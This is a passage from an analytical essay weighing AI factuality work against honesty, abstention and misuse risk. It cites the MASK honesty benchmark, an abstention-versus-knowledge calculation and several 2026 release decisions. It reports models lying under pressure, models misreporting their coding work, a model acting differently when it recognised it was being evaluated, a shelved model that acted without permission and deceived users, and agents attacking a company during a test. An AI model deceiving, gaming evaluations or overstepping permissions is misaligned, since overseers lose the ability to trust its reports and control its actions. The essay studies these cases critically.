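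Correlations can also change. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA scores had been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and they thought sycophancy might change in the same way. The models they tested are all obsolete, so anyone setting priorities now would have to repeat the calculation on current ones.

TruthfulQA also measures only a narrow part of factuality. The 81.2% comes from a multiple-choice version, in which the model can't abstain and doesn't cite anything. The result supports leaving knowledge to capability work, but it isn't evidence about abstention or groundedness. Later results suggest that those two need separate attention. On AA-Omniscience, most leading models' knowledge improved faster than their ability to recognize its limits, and Gemini 3 Pro recalled more than its predecessor but strayed more often from a supplied document.

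Even a property that improves with capability may improve too slowly. A hospital that uses a model this year has to deal with that model's errors, even if the next model makes fewer.

### Whether honesty comes with scale

MASK, the test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own neutral answers, provides the most direct evidence on this question. Ren and colleagues built it from 1,500 scenarios of six kinds. The score is:

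honesty score = 100% − share of scenarios in which the model lies

Models trained with more compute were more accurate but tended to be less honest (the rank correlation between compute and honesty was −59.9%). Grok 2 lied in 63% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

Two checks suggest that the test measures something real. The researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers with the pressure to lie removed, and its admissions and denials matched the test's labels in 83.6% of cases.

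However, the scoring has a flaw that could exaggerate the decline in honesty. MASK never counts an answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief for it to contradict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model has consistent beliefs in 50 scenarios and lies in 20 of them, while a large model has consistent beliefs in 80 and lies in 32. Both lie in 40% of the scenarios where they have consistent beliefs, but their honesty scores, calculated over 100 scenarios, are 80% and 68%. Ren and colleagues found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, so part of the −59.9% may reflect more opportunities to lie.

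Some of the scenarios also include direct requests for a falsehood. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard from one of the organizations behind the test, reports that these requests appear in 15% to 25% of most kinds of scenario and about half of disinformation scenarios. A model that complies is doing what its user asked, which is closer to misuse than to deceiving the user.

More recent scores show that honesty doesn't have to fall as models improve. The highest scores on the leaderboard are about 96%. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95%, up from 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%, and o3-mini on its high setting scored 47%. All four models date from 2025, so differences in how companies trained them probably explain more of the gap than differences in capability do. The scenario writers tested their prompts against seven models from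 2024, so the prompts may be less effective on newer models and overstate their honesty.

Even small interventions can improve honesty. In the original experiments, adding an instruction to be honest raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by about 9 and 12 points. Honesty is therefore a good candidate for safety work, since more capable models aren't reliably more honest and targeted effort seems to help.

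Honesty can also improve or worsen from one version to the next, as it did across OpenAI's 2026 models. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. The even more capable GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI decided not to release it.

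But good results on such tests are becoming harder to trust. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found references to being evaluated in Astra's written reasoning in about 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment (how well its behavior matches what people want). A company that wants to know whether its model reports its work honestly should therefore also compare the model's reports from ordinary use with logs of what it did.

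### Comparing better knowledge with better abstention

Suppose a team has a model that, out of 100 questions, answers 60 correctly, gets 32 wrong and abstains on 8. The team can take on only one of two projects. The first adds knowledge, which raises the right answers to 70 and cuts the wrong ones to 24. The second improves abstention, which leaves the right answers at 60 and cuts the wrong ones to 16.

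The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k points, so that k plays the same role as the penalty in the scoring rules described earlier. The knowledge project is worth 70 − 24k and the abstention project 60 − 16k. Abstention wins when:

60 − 16k > 70 − 24k, so 8k > 10, so k > 1.25

Abstention usually also removes some right answers. If the second project loses 10 right answers, its total is 50 − 16k, which is higher than the first project's only when 8k > 20, or k > 2.5. The table gives the total for each option at four values of k.

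| Option | Right | Wrong | Abstained | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 | 32 | 8 | 28 | −4 | −36 | −228 |
| Better knowledge | 70 | 24 | 6 | 46 | 22 | −2 | −146 |
| Better abstention | 60 | 16 | 24 | 44 | 28 | 12 | −84 |
| Better abstention, 10 right answers lost | 50 | 16 | 34 | 34 | 18 | 2 | −94 |

For film dates, k is probably below 1, so the team should add knowledge. For drug doses, k might be 9 or far higher, which makes every option worse than a model that never answers. Neither project would make this model fit to give doses from memory. The team should first have it check the current leaflet, or keep it from answering dose questions. If people will ask it for doses anyway, abstention still does the least damage.

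Losing only 10 right answers to avoid 16 errors is also optimistic. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well lost about two right answers for each error it avoided. At that rate, the second project would leave 28 right answers and 16 wrong ones. It would beat the knowledge project only when k exceeded 5.25, and at those values the model would be worse than having no model. A team in this position should improve how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones before making it abstain more.

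The calculation changes if capability work will add the knowledge anyway. A safety team whose colleagues are already training a better model doesn't have to choose between the projects, so it should start from the improved model, with 70 right and 24 wrong. Suppose abstention training again halves the wrong answers and loses one right answer in six. That leaves about 58 right and 12 wrong, so the model loses roughly 12 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. Abstention training is then worthwhile whenever k is above about 1, a much lower threshold than 2.5. Estimating first what capability work will deliver on its own can therefore change whether a team decides to do abstention training.

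The benefit of abstention training shrinks as knowledge grows, as adamk and colleagues would predict. Halving the errors avoids 16 wrong answers per 100 on the current model and 12 on the improved one. But k may rise if people check a more accurate model less, because each remaining error then does more harm on average. A team should therefore estimate k again for each new model.

### What researchers and users put first

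The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its 2025 report on the future of the field, and most respondents doubted that anyone would soon solve the problems of factuality and trustworthiness. They were predicting difficulty, and a hard problem is not necessarily the most urgent one. The survey also came before most of the gains of 2026.

Users' priorities are harder to establish, because what people say they want can conflict with what they choose. They clearly notice some errors, since OpenAI builds one of its factuality tests from ChatGPT conversations that users flagged. The test measures whether a new model makes any error in these conversations and whether it repeats the reported one. But users may also dislike hedging, since first-person hedges made participants in the hedging experiment less willing to use the assistant. This is another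 reason to direct safety effort at abstention, which the market is less likely to pay for.

Companies advertise low hallucination rates. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

| Version of the page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate ÷ Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, September 3 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
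| Later that day | 2.0% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| By the evening of September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

Astra's apparent advantage over Sol therefore grew from about threefold to nearly fivefold, then returned to about threefold. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test setup, and that its changes were meant to give the best estimate. That is reasonable, but when the rate is only 4%, a few points are enough to change the conclusion. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gave almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. A buyer can't use such a figure to set priorities without running a similar test.

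OpenAI gave factuality less prominence in what it presented as safety. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of the Astra launch. They include cyberattack capability, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, but not factual accuracy. The full system card covers hallucinations in a short section with a single test.

### What has delayed releases

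Decisions to hold a model back are better evidence of a company's priorities than lists, because delay costs the company money. OpenAI made several such decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. In August it slowed work on Astra because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had already released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June. An Anthropic executive called that release "deliberately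 more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The case closest to factuality is OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

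False statements therefore helped to stop a release, but they were statements about the model's own actions. The company did not cite wrong answers about the world in any of these cases. OpenAI's reasoning in the Astra system card helps explain the difference. A model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and its deception may also indicate that it puts finishing a task ahead of safety. A factual error such as a wrong film date raises neither concern. This is a reason to devote more resources to honesty about completed work than the direct harm of each false report would justify, because monitoring, testing and human approval all work less well when a model's account of itself is unreliable.

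The lack of release delays over ordinary errors is weak evidence that these errors matter less. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor and found that the new model had regressed. A company that mainly looks for regressions will rarely block a model over factuality if each new model makes somewhat fewer errors than the last, even if many errors remain. A fixed limit for serious uses, such as a maximum share of wrong answers to questions about drug doses, would catch high error rates that such comparisons miss.

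Rules that focus on single disasters can also miss harm that accumulates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a chatbot 200 million health questions a week, and that one answer in 10 million contributes to a grave injury. That makes 20 injuries a week, or about 1,000 a year, although no single one would come close to counting as a catastrophe. Work on cyberattacks and weapons may still deserve more money, since the worst outcomes there are far larger and harder to reverse. But a company has to estimate the total harm from factual errors before it decides, even if no single error is catastrophic.

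### Whether greater accuracy also helps malicious users

One argument against treating factuality as pure safety work is that accurate information also helps people who want to cause harm. Someone trying to make a toxin gains more from a model that gets the steps right than from one that invents them. The test results in *Safetywashing* support this concern. The correlation between capability and safety was −87.5% for biological knowledge, −81.1% for chemical knowledge and −86.0% for cybersecurity, so more capable models tended to know more about these subjects. Ren and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable, even if it becomes more truthful.

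The tests behind those figures use multiple-choice questions, so they measure what a model knows, not whether it would help an attacker or whether the attacker would succeed. Developers can train a model to refuse, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. shash42 pointed out that the correlation could turn positive if developers began removing such knowledge from their most capable models.

The argument applies mainly to adding knowledge. Training a model to abstain more often, or to report more honestly whether it finished a task, does not teach it new chemistry. But a model that marked the doubtful steps in a procedure would still help an attacker, who would know which ones to check. Retrieval can also raise the risk if it lets a model collect scattered technical details that it never stored.

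A rough formula shows how a developer can offset the added risk:

expected harm from misuse = number of attempts × chance the model helps × chance its help leads to harm × severity

If better knowledge raises the third factor by 20% and stronger safeguards halve the second, expected harm falls by 40% (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). With unchanged safeguards, it rises by 20%. Capability work alone is unlikely to supply those safeguards, because Ren and colleagues found that resistance to the three kinds of jailbreak they tested had a weak or moderate negative correlation with capability (−28.4% to −42.8%).

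Limiting a model's general knowledge would be a poor defense against misuse. It would deny correct answers to everyone who asks about medicines to hinder a few attackers, who could switch to another model. A developer can instead improve the model's ordinary medical knowledge while restricting the much narrower set of details that matter for weapons. Because the two overlap in places, any project that adds scientific knowledge should include new misuse tests before release, even if the project was meant only to reduce errors.
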